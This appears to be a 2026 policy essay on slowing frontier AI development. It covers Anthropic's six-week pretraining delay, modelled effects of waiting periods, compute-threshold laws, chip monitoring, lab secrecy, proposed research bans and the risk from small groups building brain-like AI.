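Anthropic chose on its own to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the key passage of Amodei's essay about the delay. Amodei says no incident prompted it, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic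 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

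The same model gives larger effects for a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The table shows how long each wait would delay three milestones if developers kept to it throughout.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
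|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's. They attribute the short delay to researchers continuing to work with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. All these figures are medians or single estimates from a model of events that have never happened.

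If the estimate for the six-week delay is even roughly right, the delay helps outsiders very little. Anthropic's competitors gain a few days at most, while Anthropic gets six weeks to improve its security, and better security makes its models harder for outsiders to steal.

If the three safety-focused labs stopped completely and for a long time while everyone else kept up the same pace, they would lose their lead within about a year, or somewhat later if rivals slowed down without new frontier models to distil from. Open-weight models are only about three to nine months behind the leading closed ones. The new leaders would most likely be companies such as xAI, Meta, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and a group with 1,000 chips would still be far behind.

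A long pause would also give a small group working on a new paradigm more time. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to arrive 5 to 25 years from 2025. A delay of a few months would therefore hardly matter, but a stop of several years might let his outsiders find it before language models reached superintelligence. If the pause applied only to large language models, bored researchers might leave to work on alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and other developers could rent any they gave up.

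Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to risk a long pause, mostly because of China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China proved determined to race, American developers would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

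Other companies may be willing to join a more limited slowdown. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's November call for guardrails. A company gives up little by supporting a rule that would bind everyone when the rule does not yet exist. Still, a company that fears losing its lead has reason to want such a rule.

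How much a pause achieves also depends on what the labs would do with the time. Amodei thinks there was little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good reason to slow down if the first dangerous AI is a language model, but the benefit would be much smaller if that AI came from a paradigm those researchers hadn't studied.

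### Laws that apply above a certain size

Most laws on frontier AI identify the developers they cover by training compute, revenue or both.

| Law | Training compute, in operations | Yearly revenue | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $500 million for the strictest duties | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $500 million for the strictest duties | January 2027 |
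| EU, AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ for "systemic risk" | No threshold | August 2025 |

Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, covers the three state laws, which all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's law combines the two thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold has to publish information about it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Only developers that also exceed the revenue threshold have to register and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A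 training run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $210 million at $3 per chip-hour, so neither the paperwork nor the fines would heavily burden a company that could afford such a run.

The next table shows how long different developers would need to reach the thresholds, assuming their H100s run at 40% of top speed.

| Developer | Chips | $10^{25}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
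| The group Byrnes imagines | 10 | 80 years | 800 years |
| A well-funded small group | 1,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| A startup that spends $1.2 billion in a year | 46,000 | 6 days | 9 weeks |

The best-funded startups could easily cross the compute threshold. But most of them have no product and no revenue, so in New York they would have to report serious incidents but not publish a safety framework. This exemption is odd for a company that plans to build superintelligence before it sells anything. Legislators could fix this by counting the money a developer has raised or spent as well as its revenue.

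No such fix would cover the group with ten chips. A two-week training run on ten H100s uses about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, one 20,000th of the threshold in California and New York. To cover it, a law would have to apply to anyone who spent about $10,000 on compute, including many students. Algorithmic progress also weakens any fixed threshold. Even if methods become only three times as efficient each year, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will take about $10^{25}$ in two years.

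Some of the laws exempt outsiders directly. The New York law doesn't apply to accredited universities in the state or to Empire AI, a research consortium (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). The EU's law leaves out models that developers build only for scientific research, and AI that governments use only for defence or national security. It lets the European Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough, but the Commission would first have to know the model existed.

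### Monitoring the chips

Governments could instead keep track of AI chips, which only a few factories make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a deal. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The time a new chip took to answer signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which could be hard to find.

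Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could check the record by repeating parts of that work elsewhere. Regulators could also limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to everything outside. The group can still run models that answer users' questions, but it can't efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run.

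This is probably the best available way to detect a secret state programme, which would need a lot of chips and might hide them among ordinary data centres. It would be politically difficult, because rival governments would have to let each other's inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, most of the technical methods also still needed years of development. They warn that a state could spread one training run over many sites with, say, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

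Even a very strict system would miss the smallest developers. Ten H100s would fit inside one of those groups of 128, where the connections are fast enough for training. If Byrnes is right that a gaming graphics card is enough, the developer might not need anything that the system counts as an AI chip. He thinks it is only slightly better for governments to know where the giant data centres are than not to know.

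### Keeping methods secret

A safety-focused lab that wants to stay at the frontier without helping everyone else can protect its research better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The lowest two add little burden, since they are mostly good computer security and sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. The third, meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, begins to get in the way of research because staff can't use their own devices and the company monitors unusual behaviour.

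The fourth and fifth levels are meant to defend against governments. Some employees might have to take holidays so that anything they were hiding would come to light while they were away. At the highest level, they might live on site and work on only one secret project. The specialists RAND consulted mostly agreed that such measures would be expensive and disruptive, but disagreed about when the security would be worth it. These measures make theft less likely, but they can't stop another group from having the same idea. They also make it harder for safety researchers outside a company to learn what it is building.

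Academics could hold back dangerous results too. Physicists tried this in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments that might help someone build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 American physicists did withhold some papers, including a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got a worse result and chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much difference the secrecy made, but the episode suggests that withholding results can sometimes slow a rival.

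The physicists knew what they were afraid of, but a researcher with a small improvement to an obscure learning algorithm may see no reason to keep it quiet. A young academic who doesn't publish also may not get a job. And publication restraint wouldn't affect a group that never planned to publish.

Byrnes also thinks that if the method for a brain-like AI became public, so many people could use it that there would be no time for anything else. If it stayed secret, outsiders couldn't assess the risk or do most of the safety research. The least bad case might be one careful group that is far ahead, keeps its method very secret and uses up its lead on testing, but he thinks that would gain months at best.

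### Restricting the research itself

A law that applied to research regardless of its size would cover small groups, at least on paper. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

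Defining the offence by what a system can do avoids the problem of thresholds, since ten people with ten chips would be breaking the law if their system had one of the traits. But, as Reason's title suggests, a broad list of traits could ban AI that people already use. Enforcement would also be difficult. In Byrnes's scenario, the AI may show no impressive abilities until a single training run takes it to superintelligence, so inspectors might have no precursor to find. An American law also wouldn't bind a laboratory in another country.

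In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. It would target what the largest labs are doing now and leave most ordinary research alone. It would not cover Byrnes's scenario, in which the leap doesn't require an AI that improves itself.

Lifland favours a limit on the compute that companies use for AI research. This would slow the frontier labs, which do most of their research on large numbers of chips, but it would do much less to slow a small group. Even a cap of eight H100s would have prevented only about half of the innovations on Barnett's list.

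A treaty could combine several of these measures. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft in November 2025, which Lifland mentions as one possible deal. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and dangerous AI research. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Ten H100s would be below that limit, so the treaty would have to rely on the research ban to stop Byrnes's group.

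Governments would need people to tell them about illegal research that used so few chips. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work well for checking many kinds of agreement, and both have been used before. These methods would work best on a large state programme with thousands of employees, and worst on a few friends who believed in what they were doing. Looking for such a group without a tip would mean watching a great deal of ordinary science. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who play with small models and post the results online that discussing it is a waste of time.

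### Campaigns against language models, and early preparation

Byrnes would like superintelligence to come later, but he worries that public campaigns may not delay it. Most of these campaigns are about language models and the companies that sell them. A researcher who wants to replace language models with something more powerful can agree with all the campaigns' complaints and present their own research as the solution.

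He says nearly everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to persuade colleagues and regulators as well as themselves. A campaign that got governments to restrict language models and fund "safer" alternatives could speed up the research he fears most.

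Campaigners still have reason to press the large labs, which are building the most capable AI today and have had real accidents. Some alternatives may also turn out to be easier to control. But campaigners can ask of every design what it could do if it worked and how anyone would know that it was safe. Byrnes supports campaigns that explain the danger of powerful AI in general, though he expects them to delay such AI only slightly.

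His other advice is to start safety research on different kinds of AI while they still look useless. If superintelligence arrives within two years of the first impressive result, there will be little time to work out how to give such a system good goals or test it in a secure environment. He doesn't expect early versions of the new AI to help much, because once they were good enough to do safety research, inventing superintelligence would be far easier for them.

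Before a new method exists to test, researchers can study the brain, as Byrnes does, and examine the small models that startups and universities are already building. Some of this work will be wasted if language models reach superintelligence first, or if the next paradigm has little in common with the brain. Working out how a brain-like AI would behave could also help others build one, so researchers may have to keep some results to themselves. Even so, a few dozen people could start for far less than the cost of one frontier training run, without knowing which outsider will make the breakthrough.
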